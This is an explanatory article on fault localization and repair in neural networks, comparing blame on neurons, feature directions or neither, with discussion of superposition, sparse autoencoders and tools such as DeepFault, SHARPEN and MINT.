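# Polysemantic neurons and the search for faults in neural networks: whether to blame neurons, feature directions or neither

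## Neurons, features and what counts as a fault

Fault localization is a debugging technique from software engineering. A tool runs a program on a set of tests, compares the runs that fail with the runs that pass, and ranks the parts of the program by how likely each is to contain the bug. Since 2019, researchers have applied the technique to neural networks, ranking neurons instead of lines of code. Some methods then modify the highest-ranked neurons to try to correct the network's mistakes.

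However, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A neuron near the top of the list may contribute to mistakes on one kind of input and be useful on another. This makes it unclear whether the neuron is the right thing to blame, or even whether a network can have a faulty part the way a program can have a faulty line.

### Neurons and the coordinates of a layer

A neural network passes a list of numbers, called a vector, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a table of numbers, called weights, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples to lower a measure of the network's error.

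Neuron number i of a layer computes

h_i = σ(w_i·x + b_i)

where x is the layer's input, w_i the neuron's incoming weights, b_i a constant and σ the nonlinear function. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The product w_i·x is large when the input resembles the pattern of the weights, so a ReLU neuron works as a detector with a threshold. Together the numbers h_i make up the vector h, the layer's hidden activations, and a neuron is one coordinate of that vector.

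In a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, these neurons are in blocks called MLPs. An MLP block multiplies its input by a weight matrix, W_in, applies σ to get the hidden activations, and multiplies those by a second matrix, W_out, to get its output. The model adds this output to a running sum, the residual stream, from which later blocks take their input. Llama and many other current models use a gated version. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes such a block as multiplying σ(W_gate x) entry by entry by a second projection, W_up x, before applying the final matrix. Each neuron therefore has two incoming weight vectors and one outgoing weight vector.

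The hidden activations and the block's output are both vectors inside the same block, but only the hidden activations have what interpretability researchers call a privileged basis: coordinates that the architecture itself singles out. A short piece of algebra, which *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) goes through, shows why the output lacks one. Suppose someone rotates the vector between blocks, so that x becomes Qx for some rotation matrix Q (QᵀQ = I), and compensates in the weights by replacing W_in with W_inQᵀ and W_out with QW_out. The block now computes W_inQᵀQx, which equals W_in x. The rotation has cancelled before the nonlinearity, every neuron has the activation it had before, and the block's output comes out rotated by Q, for the next block to cancel in its turn. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this freedom to run language models at 4-bit precision, with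 no change to the model's output from the rotation itself. Coordinate 17 of a block's output is therefore an accident of bookkeeping. (One common component spoils the symmetry slightly: LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector, which marks out the direction in which all coordinates are equal.)

Rotating the hidden activations does not work in the same way, because σ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes of coordinates are compatible with a given nonlinearity. For ReLU, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), these amount to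 reordering the neurons and rescaling each by a positive factor, neither of which mixes neurons. Godfrey and colleagues speculate that this may justify the common habit of studying single neurons rather than arbitrary combinations of them.

There is also some experimental support. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) describes a test on image classifiers in which the experimenters applied a random rotation to a layer's representation and retrained the rest of the network to cope with it. Retraining could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell, more so in the later layers. However, the coordinates of the residual stream also behave specially in trained models, even though the architecture gives them no reason to. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, provisionally attributed this to Adam, a standard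 training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons of neurons with learned features confused the two vectors, using block outputs as the neurons. They looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce the model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. The sets were about a hundred times smaller with hidden activations than with block outputs.

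### Features, and two reasons why a neuron can look mixed

Neurons respond to features, but the field has no agreed definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider defining a feature as any function of the input or any property that humans understand, but lean towards a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features as the units of a representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors. For deciding what to blame for a fault, it is enough to define a feature as a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this biography is about a woman".

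Most work on the subject assumes that networks write features into a layer additively:

h = Σ f_i w_i

Here f_i is the strength of feature i on the current input (zero if the feature is absent) and w_i is its feature direction, the vector along which the network writes it. The literature also uses w for a neuron's incoming weights, but in the discussion of features below it always means the direction. The equation is a well-supported hypothesis about trained networks. Its best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender had its own direction. The hypothesis may not cover everything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses models in which the days of the week appear to lie on a circle in a two-dimensional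 plane, although researchers dispute what the circle means.

If a feature direction points along one of the neuron axes, a single neuron carries that feature. Often feature directions don't line up with the axes, and the neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that is active both for pictures of cats and for pictures of cars.

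It is tempting to conclude that the layer has run out of room, but that doesn't follow. Picture a layer with two neurons and two features whose directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The activations are then

h_1 = (f_1 − f_2)/√2 and h_2 = (f_1 + f_2)/√2

and each neuron responds to both features. Yet the two directions are perpendicular, and anyone who knows them can recover f_1 exactly as (h_1 + h_2)/√2. Someone has merely turned the features 45 degrees away from the neuron axes. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to separate polysemanticity, which depends on the choice of coordinates, from superposition, which does not.

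In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the feature directions must overlap. If small overlaps are acceptable, the layer can store many more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions increases exponentially with the dimension, as Elhage and colleagues note.

The price of overlap is interference. Suppose all feature directions have length one, and a later layer estimates feature i by taking the product of h with w_i. It gets

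w_i·h = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} f_j (w_i·w_j)

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is the interference, which is the error in the estimate caused by other active features with overlapping directions. In the rotated example it is zero, since w_1·w_2 = 0. Under superposition it is zero only when no overlapping feature is active or when contributions of opposite sign cancel. Networks can still function despite interference if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Two overlapping features then seldom occur together, and a nonlinearity such as ReLU can remove much of the small interference that remains.

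A neuron can have mixed responses for different reasons, and the reason affects where to assign blame. A better choice of coordinates gives every feature its own axis if the cause is rotation, but not if it is superposition, because then there are too few axes. Bereska and Gavves list noise during training as another possible cause. Dropout, for example, switches off neurons at random, which favors networks that spread one feature over several neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real model.

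### Dictionaries of features

To list the features of a layer in superposition one needs more directions than the layer has coordinates. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second model that researchers train on the activations of the first. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, its encoder and decoder are

z = σ(Uh + b) and ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder turns the activation vector h into a much longer vector z, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original from it. In the standard early version training minimizes

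‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the absolute values in z, weighted by the constant λ. Minimizing both terms trains the SAE to reconstruct each activation vector from a few active entries of z. Each entry and its corresponding column of D form a dictionary feature, and the column is a candidate feature direction.

It is only a candidate, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary in advance and training rewards sparse reconstruction, which does not guarantee that the columns match anything the network uses. Shi and colleagues call the entries of z "latents" for this reason. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and the difference e = h − ĥ is the SAE's error term. Researchers who trace a computation through dictionary features usually keep e as an extra, unexplained unit, so that the parts still sum to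 what the network computed.

A transcoder is similar in form to an SAE, but it takes an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output. It is a sparse approximation of the block's computation, whereas an SAE only describes a vector the network has already computed.

### Why a network's fault differs from a program's

In software the vocabulary is fairly settled. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (de Souza, Chaim and Kon, 2016) takes its definitions from an IEEE standard. A fault is an incorrect step, process or data definition that a developer put into the program. Executing it may make the program's internal state incorrect, which is an error in the narrow sense. If that state leads to a wrong output, the result is a failure. For example, if a rule admits everyone aged 18 or over and a programmer writes "age > 18", the fault is in that line whether or not anyone runs it, and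 a colleague can point to the line and say what it should have been. The failure appears when someone who is exactly 18 applies.

Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) applied the method to neural networks in *DeepFault*. They counted how often each hidden neuron was active when the network was right and when it was wrong, much as a debugging tool counts how many passing and failing tests execute a statement. They used formulas from software debugging to turn these counts into a suspiciousness score, and interpreted a high score as a sign that training had not calibrated the neuron's weights correctly. They looked for a set of suspicious neurons rather than a single one because a network's output combines the contributions of many neurons.

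Only some of the vocabulary of software faults carries over to neural networks. "Failure" does, since a classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit has failed. An error in the narrow sense is harder to define, because there is usually no specification of what the activation of neuron 212 should have been. A fault is the hardest to define, because even when a network fails, the training code may be correct and the algorithm may have set every weight as designed. A failed test is also weaker evidence of a fault than it is in ordinary software. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) starts from the observation that trained networks do not reach 100% accuracy, so some tests fail even in a network that everyone regards as good.

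A weaker, counterfactual notion remains, in which the fault is whatever part of the network one could change to stop a class of failures while keeping the correct behaviour. More than one part may fit this description. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) found a similar problem in the programs that build and train networks. Judged against a single accepted repair for each fault, the best of four localization tools found about a third of what it should have (an average recall of 0.31). When the evaluation also accepted other changes that improved the trained model at least as much, the largest improvement in recall was from 0.31 to 0.61. There seems to be even less reason to expect a unique answer among millions of weights than among lines of code that somebody wrote.

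Localization means identifying the parts responsible for a failure, and repair means changing the trained network to stop the failure without retraining it from scratch. *Arachne* (2019) does these in separate phases. The first picks out weights that are likely to be related to the misbehaviour. The second searches for new values for those weights and scores each attempt on inputs that the network got wrong and on inputs that it got right. It includes the latter because a repair can break behaviour that was correct, which is called a regression. According to *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), some studies had reduced regressions, but no known study had reported a repair without any.

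Where a method locates a fault also depends on which parts of the network it searches. *FairFLRep* (2025) describes a procedure that selects weights with both a large effect on the output and a large share in the error, but it considers only the last layer to keep the search small. Such a procedure cannot trace a fault to an earlier layer.

A suspiciousness score is a correlation between a unit's activity and the network's failures. To find out whether the unit makes any difference, researchers ablate it by fixing its value, then run the network again and see what changes. Zero ablation sets the unit to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Zero ablation is simpler, but Arora and colleagues caution that it can put the network into a state that does not occur on ordinary inputs. Researchers can ablate a dictionary feature, or a whole set of units, in the same way.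 Ablating a polysemantic neuron removes its contribution to every feature it helps represent, so the result shows how much the neuron matters but not which of its features caused the failures.

Researchers hold three positions on what to blame for a fault in a neural network. Some blame neurons, which are the network's own coordinates and can be found without a second model. Others blame feature directions or dictionary features, because a neuron may mix the feature behind a failure with features that work well. Still others argue that some faults lie in the way many units combine, so no single neuron or feature is to blame. The three groups disagree on four questions: how much neurons in trained networks mix features, whether dictionary features are part of the network or artifacts of the tool that produced them, whether one can tell where to repair a fault from where it is found, and whether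 it makes sense to repair a single neuron that has other functions.

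## The case for blaming neurons

People who blame neurons argue from how a network computes. Its architecture singles out neurons as coordinates, whereas a feature direction is a pattern that somebody has to find across many neurons. They therefore see neurons as the obvious candidates if a trained network has faulty parts at all.

Neurons are also easy to measure. One run of the network gives the activation of every neuron, and two researchers with the same network and the same input will get the same numbers. To measure a dictionary feature, someone first has to train a sparse autoencoder and accept its error term. Neurons leave no error term. If v_i is the column of W_out that belongs to neuron i, the output of an MLP block is

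Σ h_i v_i

A block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus a constant in blocks that have one. The block's direct effect on a wrong answer can therefore be split exactly into the effects of these terms. The split is exact whether or not the individual terms mean anything, so exactness alone doesn't make neurons sensible units of blame, but it does ensure that none of the block's direct effect is left out.

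Someone who suspects a neuron also knows which weights to change: its incoming weights, its constant b_i and its outgoing weights v_i. Changing v_i has no effect on inputs that leave the neuron at zero. The repaired network keeps the same size and architecture, and nobody has to run a dictionary alongside it.

Finally, mathematical solvers can work with neurons directly. Fixing which ReLU neurons are on and which are at zero makes the whole network a linear function, the kind solvers handle best. *NNrepair* (2021) combines fault localization with constraint solving to find new weights for image classifiers. QNNRepair, a tool by Song, Sun and colleagues (2023), does something similar for networks that lose accuracy when their weights are stored at lower precision. It uses software fault localization to pick the neurons that cause the loss, then computes new weights for them with a mixed-integer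 linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. Such tools don't guarantee that a repair works beyond the tests, unlike the "provable repair" methods that *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) contrasts them with.

Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for subject-verb agreement, which suggests that at least some behaviours don't depend on most of the neurons in a layer. Blaming neurons would be of little use if every behaviour did.

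### DeepFault's suspiciousness scores

Eniser and colleagues built DeepFault around four counts for each neuron. They set a threshold above which a neuron is active, ran the network on a test set, and counted:

- a_f, the tests on which the neuron was active and the network was wrong
- a_s, the tests on which the neuron was active and the network was right
- n_f, the tests on which the neuron was inactive and the network was wrong
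- n_s, the tests on which the neuron was inactive and the network was right

Together these counts make up the neuron's hit spectrum, and they add up to the number of tests. Only hidden neurons have a hit spectrum, because input neurons just hold the data and Eniser and colleagues regard output neurons as adding up what earlier layers have computed.

Three formulas from software debugging turn the counts into a suspiciousness score:

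Tarantula = [a_f / (a_f + n_f)] / [a_f / (a_f + n_f) + a_s / (a_s + n_s)]

Ochiai = a_f / √((a_f + n_f)(a_f + a_s))

D* = a_f³ / (a_s + n_f)

Tarantula compares how often the neuron is active when the network fails with how often it is active when the network succeeds. Ochiai also gives a higher score to a neuron that is active in a large share of all the failures. D* does this much more strongly because it raises a_f to an adjustable power, which Eniser and colleagues set to 3.

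The formulas can disagree about the same neurons. Suppose a network fails 50 tests out of 1,000, and consider three invented neurons:

| Neuron | Active on failed tests (of 50) | Active on passed tests (of 950) | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 190 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 320 |
| B | 10 | 19 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 17 |
| C | 50 | 950 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 132 |

Tarantula ranks B first because B is ten times as likely to be active on a failure as on a success, even though it is inactive on 40 of the 50 failures. Ochiai and D* rank A first. D* also ranks C above B, although C is active on every input and so carries no information about failure.

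DeepFault sorts the neurons by score and keeps the top k, breaking ties in favour of neurons closer to the output. Eniser and colleagues concede that finding a single defective neuron "has limited value". In their experiments, k ranged from 1 to 10 for small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and from 10 to 50 for larger ones trained on photographs (CIFAR-10).

### What the DeepFault experiment tested

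To check whether the chosen neurons were really suspicious, Eniser and colleagues took images that the network classified correctly and altered them to excite those neurons. For each image, they calculated how changing each pixel would affect the activation of each suspicious neuron, averaged the results over the neurons, and changed the pixels accordingly. They changed no pixel by more than 10% of its range, so the altered images look much like the originals. Then they measured how many of the altered images the network still classified correctly. As a control, they did the same in five independent runs with randomly chosen neurons, drawn from the layers in roughly the same proportions as the suspicious ones.

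On the first digit network (MNIST_1), exciting the single neuron with the highest Ochiai score reduced accuracy on the altered images to 0.16, compared with 0.59 for a random neuron. On the first photograph network (CIFAR_1), exciting the ten neurons with the highest Ochiai scores also reduced accuracy to 0.16, compared with 0.79 for ten random ones. D* did well on most of the digit networks but no better than random on the photographs. With ten neurons on CIFAR_1, its accuracy stayed at 0.90. Eniser and colleagues point out that on another of the photograph networks D* chose mostly neurons in early layers, which have less influence on the final decision. The advantage of the other formulas over random selection also varied. On the third photograph network, which has a single fully connected hidden layer of 512 neurons, accuracy was 0.88 with Ochiai and 0.91 with random neurons.

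The large gaps are good evidence that high-scoring neurons can break predictions. Depth in the network cannot easily explain the gaps, since the random neurons were distributed similarly across layers. However, the test may not have isolated the chosen neurons, because altering an image to excite the top few usually excited the next few on the list as well. This may be why exciting one neuron did about as much damage on MNIST_1 as exciting ten.

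Eniser and colleagues also conclude that training had left the weights of these neurons in a bad state, but the experiment doesn't support that. Consider a digit network with a neuron that detects the horizontal bar at the top of a 7. Some people write a 1 with a long stroke at the top, and the network misclassifies these as 7s. The neuron gets a high score because, among pictures of 1s, it is active mainly on the failures. Exciting it on a well-written 1 may well turn the answer into a 7, as in the experiment. Yet the neuron may be detecting bars correctly. The mistake could be that a later layer gives the bar too much weight, or that the network lacks another neuron to tell the two digits apart.

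The example also shows how a useful neuron can look purely harmful, even when it isn't polysemantic. Eniser and colleagues analysed the network one class at a time, reasoning that images of the same class produce similar activations. If the counts for the digit 1 come only from pictures of 1s, the neuron's hit spectrum leaves out its correct work on 7s.

Testing whether the suspicious neurons caused the original errors would require changing them, rerunning the network on the images it got wrong and checking whether the errors disappeared. Eniser and colleagues left repair to future work.

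### From suspicion to repair

Later tools do try to fix the neurons they find. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (2022) introduced CARE, which finds "guilty" neurons by causal analysis instead of by counting, then optimizes their weights. CARE targeted backdoors, among other faults. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding images with a hidden trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to the training data. The network learns to put any image with the trigger into a class the attacker chose, but otherwise behaves normally. CARE cut the success rate of these attacks from over 98% to less than 1%.

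*Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents INNER, a repair method that uses a model probe, a tool from interpretability research, to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour. INNER then optimizes the neurons that contribute most. Other repair methods also improved when Chen and colleagues gave them the neurons INNER had found, which is some evidence that those neurons matter to the defect and don't merely suit INNER's own optimizer.

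Planted faults seem to be the easy case for blaming neurons. NNrepair improved accuracy by 45.56 percentage points on poisoned data, where an attacker had tampered with the training set, and by 10.40 points on images altered to fool the network. It improved overall accuracy by 0.20 points. A backdoor is like a bug in a program: somebody put it there, and one can say what the network would have done without it. Neither is true of ordinary misclassifications, which may not come from a small group of neurons.

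### SHARPEN

SHARPEN, described by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, is a recent example of the approach. It handles three kinds of problem: backdoors, images altered to fool the network, and unfair treatment of groups such as races or age groups. It narrows each fault down to a few layers, then to a few neurons in those layers, and then searches for new weights. In a convolutional network it treats a filter, a small table of weights that the network slides across the image, as one neuron.

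Localization relies on Shapley values, which come from game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to a team's result over all the orders in which the team could assemble. Here the players are the activations in a layer, and the result is one of the network's outputs. Calculating the values exactly is far too slow for a network, so SHARPEN uses Deep SHAP, which approximates them in one backward pass by comparing the activations with those on a set of reference inputs.

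Sun and colleagues spell out the method for backdoors. They take the attacked network and a clean version of it, show both the same image with the trigger, and calculate the contribution S(j) of each activation j in each network. The score of a neuron is

C_N(j) = |S_faulty(j) − S_clean(j)|

and the score of a layer is the average of these differences over all its activations. In a case study on VGG16, an image classifier, the last two fully connected layers had the highest scores.

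Needing a clean network is a serious restriction, since somebody who has one could use it instead. The comparison also works only because the attacked network is the clean one after ten more rounds of training on data with the trigger added, so neuron 17 is roughly the same neuron in both. Two networks trained separately could have the same neurons in a different order, and subtracting them one by one would be meaningless. For the other defects, Sun and colleagues describe the comparison more loosely, as one between inputs that show the defect and inputs that don't.

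A high score also means only that the neuron's contribution rose or fell. In the VGG16 case, one channel that Sun and colleagues single out responds much more weakly in the attacked network than in the clean one. The channel may have helped cause the backdoor, or it may have lost its old function while other neurons learned the trigger.

SHARPEN repairs the network with CMA-ES, a search method that needs no derivatives. CMA-ES draws a batch of random changes to the suspicious neurons' weights, ranks them, and draws the next batch from a distribution shifted towards the best ones. It also tracks which weights do better when they change together, which is useful if the neurons depend on each other. SHARPEN ranks the changes by the sum of four penalties, which cover the defect that remains, lost accuracy on normal inputs, activations that differ from those on normal inputs, and the size of the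 change.

The results are strong (all figures are changes relative to the starting value). Across three kinds of backdoor, SHARPEN reduced the attack's success rate on VGG13 by an average of 98.73% and accuracy by 0.95%. On ResNet18, which classifies traffic signs, the success rate fell by 99.97% and accuracy rose. For images altered to fool the network, the reductions were 95.00% on VGG13 and 99.80% on ResNet18, though Sun and colleagues aimed all of these attacks at a single class, which makes them easier to resist than such attacks in general. Unfairness on two datasets about income and credit fell by 78.05% on average, and accuracy by 1.84%. The worst case was one backdoor on VGG16, where the repair worked but accuracy dropped by 11.30%.

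Comparisons with earlier tools are harder to interpret. In the reruns by Sun and colleagues, CARE took about eleven hours on VGG16 and reduced the backdoors' success by less than 2%, a much worse result than its own paper reported. INNER removed most of each backdoor on all three image networks, but the reported accuracy on one of them rose by 19.86% from 86.89%, which would make it an impossible 104%. That figure is included in the average used to calculate SHARPEN's reported lead of 10.56 points over INNER. The error favours INNER, so SHARPEN's lead on that network was probably larger, but it makes the exact margins less reliable.

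The most important experiment for the case in favour of neurons is a control in which Sun and colleagues ran the same repair on different neurons. They compared the highest-scoring ones with random ones and with the lowest-scoring ones. The table shows by how much each repair reduced the defect:

| Defect | Random neurons | Lowest-scoring neurons | Highest-scoring neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG13 | 0.51% | 0.05% | 99.12% |
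| Images altered to fool the network, VGG13 | 0.48% | 0.66% | 95.00% |
| Racial unfairness, census data | 36.36% | 16.67% | 90.80% |

This is much better evidence than DeepFault had, because it concerns the defect itself and the choice of neurons decided whether the repair worked. It would be stronger if the random neurons came from the same layers as the suspicious ones. Eniser and colleagues took this precaution, but Sun and colleagues don't mention it. Without it, part of the scores' success might come from picking the right layer.

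The evidence is less clear for racial unfairness. Changing random neurons removed more than a third of the defect, so many sets of neurons affect it, and a high score indicates a good place to intervene more than a unique location of the fault. The best set can also be larger than one might hope. When Sun and colleagues varied the number of neurons for one backdoor on VGG13, 20 gave the best balance between repair and accuracy. Smaller sets left out neurons the repair needed, and larger sets made the search harder.

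Changing the search method made less difference than changing the neurons. RACOS, another method that needs no derivatives, reduced unfairness by 87.40% on average, compared with 78.05% for the original method, but accuracy fell somewhat more.

### One or two neurons in a language model

Sun and colleagues leave large language models to future work, but other researchers had already repaired individual neurons in them. *Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) describes MINT, a method for correcting language models that write code. If the model is about to produce the wrong token (a word or piece of a word), MINT ranks neurons by their activation and by how sensitive the output is to them. For each of the ten highest-ranked neurons, it tries shifting the outgoing weights towards the direction in activation space that stands for the right token and away from the direction for the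 wrong one. It keeps the change that most reduces the gap in probability between the two tokens and repeats the process if the answer is still wrong, though changing one neuron was usually enough.

Gu and colleagues include the trial step because they distinguish the neurons that cause a failure from the neurons that can fix it. In a program, they argue, the line of code that causes a failure is also the line to fix. A neuron in a language model, however, can contribute heavily to a wrong answer and still be a poor place to correct it.

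MINT raised StarCoder2-3B's share of correct tokens in short pieces of Python from 0.810 to 0.935, measured on the same examples it had just repaired. Gu and colleagues therefore also tested each repair on related examples that needed the same correction and on unrelated examples that did not. Accuracy rose by 0.476 on the related examples and changed by 0.058 on the unrelated ones.

A control experiment replaced MINT's ranking of neurons with random numbers. MINT still consistently fixed the token in question, so editing almost any neuron is enough to do that. But accuracy on related examples rose by only 0.001. Fixing the failing test is therefore very weak evidence that the neuron was involved in the fault. The evidence for MINT's choice of neurons is that, with its own ranking, the correction carries over to other examples.

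The same four researchers have since moved from single tokens to whole programs. In *Mind the Gaps*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repaired models that kept using outdated functions of software libraries. An answer typically contains dozens of tokens that need correcting, so changing one or two neurons is no longer enough. Their method, ASTRA, changes between 0.22% and 0.95% of the neurons in the model's MLP blocks on average, and calculates all the changes together. The repaired models passed the tests on 66.7% of tasks, compared with 48.4% for the best earlier method and 20.1% without repair. However, the neurons that ranked highest for blame were mostly different from those that would contribute most to an unrestricted repair. Only 15 to 20% of the neurons in the two sets combined appeared in both.

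### What the methods do about mixed neurons

The papers on DeepFault, SHARPEN and MINT do not mention polysemanticity, but a defender of neurons could reply that the repair methods handle it in practice. SHARPEN's search penalizes any loss of accuracy on normal inputs, so changes that destroy a suspicious neuron's useful work rank worse. The search can look for a change that removes the defect and preserves the neuron's other functions, without anyone having to identify those functions. Most of SHARPEN's repairs reduce accuracy only slightly, which suggests that such changes often exist.

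This reply holds only if the sample of normal inputs covers the neuron's other uses. Losing something that matters for one image in a thousand barely changes overall accuracy on ten kinds of photograph. Gu and colleagues checked each MINT repair against 14 unrelated examples, all of them code. If the neuron also helped the model with dates in French, for example, a repair could ruin that without changing the test results.

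## The case against neurons from superposition

A repair to a model's code that also ruined its French dates would be bad luck if few neurons had several uses. Critics of neuron-level blame expect such damage wherever a layer is in superposition. Their argument has four premises:

1. The layer stores more features than it has neurons.
2. Each feature changes the activation of at least one neuron, so at least one neuron must respond to several features.
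3. A suspiciousness score counts how often a neuron is active, whichever feature made it active.
4. Changing a neuron changes its contribution to every feature it responds to.

So if one of a mixed neuron's features causes failures, the neuron's score will also depend on its harmless features, and changing the neuron will damage them.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that the second premise is an instance of the pigeonhole principle. The premise still allows for clean neurons. In a layer with 100 neurons and 101 features, 99 features could each have their own neuron, and the last two could share the remaining neuron, one as positive values and the other as negative. So the argument doesn't establish that the neuron at the top of a particular list is mixed. How likely that is depends on how common mixed neurons are, which has to be measured.

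*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a polysemantic neuron more strictly than most papers do. The neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and intervening on it must change the model's behaviour on both. A neuron that is merely active for both can make a suspiciousness score misleading, but silencing it does no harm if later layers don't use its output.

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is one of the main reasons to study directions instead of neurons, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). It gives the example of a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seems to respond to dog noses, metal poles and possibly boats. Some repair tools still target neurons. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) describes STAR, which looks for "buggy neurons" in language models and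 changes only those to limit side effects. Changing few neurons limits how many weights change, but it may not limit how many features change if each neuron responds to several.

### Three features in two neurons

A small example makes the problem concrete. A layer has two neurons and stores three features, along directions of length one that are 120 degrees apart:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−1/2, √3/2), w_3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

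The activations of the two neurons are

h_1 = f_1 − f_2/2 − f_3/2 and h_2 = (√3/2)(f_2 − f_3)

and the next layer reads feature i as ReLU(w_i·h). The product of any two of the directions is −1/2. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the three products w_i·h are therefore 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, so the readouts are 1, 0 and 0. As Shi and colleagues note, two neurons can store three features in this way without any error, provided that only one feature is active at a time.

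Now suppose that feature 3 causes every failure, so the network is wrong whenever feature 3 is active and right otherwise. The test set has 100 inputs, each with a single active feature of strength 1. Features 1 and 2 are each active on 40 inputs, and feature 3 is active on 20. Since these neurons can take negative values, a neuron counts as active if the absolute value of its activation is above 0.4.

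| Unit | Active on failed tests (of 20) | Active on passed tests (of 80) | Tarantula | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 20 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.447 |
| Neuron 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.577 |
| Readout of feature 3 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

Neuron 1 is active on every input, so it gets the same Ochiai score, 0.447, as any other always-active unit would here. Neuron 2 ranks as more suspicious, although it is active on twice as many passed tests as failed ones. The readout of feature 3 is active on all the failed tests and only those.

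Ignoring the signs lowers neuron 2's score. Its activation is negative only for feature 3, so a tool that counted negative activations separately would give it a perfect score too. But each neuron has only two sides, positive and negative, and each side can be most active for only one feature. A layer of m neurons can therefore single out at most 2m features this way, or m if they are ReLU neurons, which have no negative side.

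The next table shows what several repairs leave of each feature, measured by its own readout when no other feature is active.

| Repair | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 (the cause of the failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate neuron 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Ablate neuron 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Project out w_3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Subtract ReLU(w_3·h)w_3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ablating neuron 2 leaves only h_1, so features 2 and 3 both produce the vector (−1/2, 0). Feature 3's readout falls from 1 to 1/4, but feature 2's readout is also 1/4, whichever of the two is present. No later layer can then distinguish the failing feature from the harmless one. Mean ablation has the same problem, because it also gives neuron 2 the same value on every input. Ablating neuron 1 works even less well, since it only reduces feature 3's readout to 3/4 and erases feature 1, which no other neuron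 represents.

The other two repairs act on the direction w_3. Projecting it out means replacing h with h − (w_3·h)w_3. This removes feature 3 completely, but the other features also lose a quarter each, because their directions overlap with w_3. Feature 1, for example, has a component of −1/2 along w_3, which the projection removes. Subtracting ReLU(w_3·h)w_3 instead avoids this loss. For features 1 and 2, the product w_3·h is negative, so ReLU makes the correction zero and h doesn't change.

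This last repair amounts to adding a unit that detects feature 3 and cancels it. Building that unit requires knowing w_3, and the unit has side effects when two features are active at once. Ablation is also an unusually blunt way to repair a neuron, and editing only the incoming weight that carries feature 3 to neuron 2 would do less damage.

In the example, a defender of neurons could rightly blame the readout of feature 3, which is itself a neuron in the next layer. But the example has one readout for each of its three features, whereas the next hidden layer of a real network may well be just as short of neurons as the one before it.

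ReLU neurons can't form this triangle because their activations can't be negative. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, some stored three features in two neurons by a binary code instead. Feature A activates the first neuron, feature B the second, and feature C both. Suppose B causes the failures and is active on 20 inputs, while A and C are active on 40 each. The second neuron again gets an Ochiai score of 0.577, because it is active for C as well as B. Ablating it removes B, but C then activates only the first neuron, so the network can no longer tell C from A.

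### Blaming a set of neurons

Many repair tools attribute faults to a set of neurons rather than a single one. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* takes the top 10% of neurons as candidates, or 13 neurons in its example network. *NNrepair* compares the activations on each failing input with a pattern associated with the correct class, and flags every neuron in the layer whose activation differs from the pattern.

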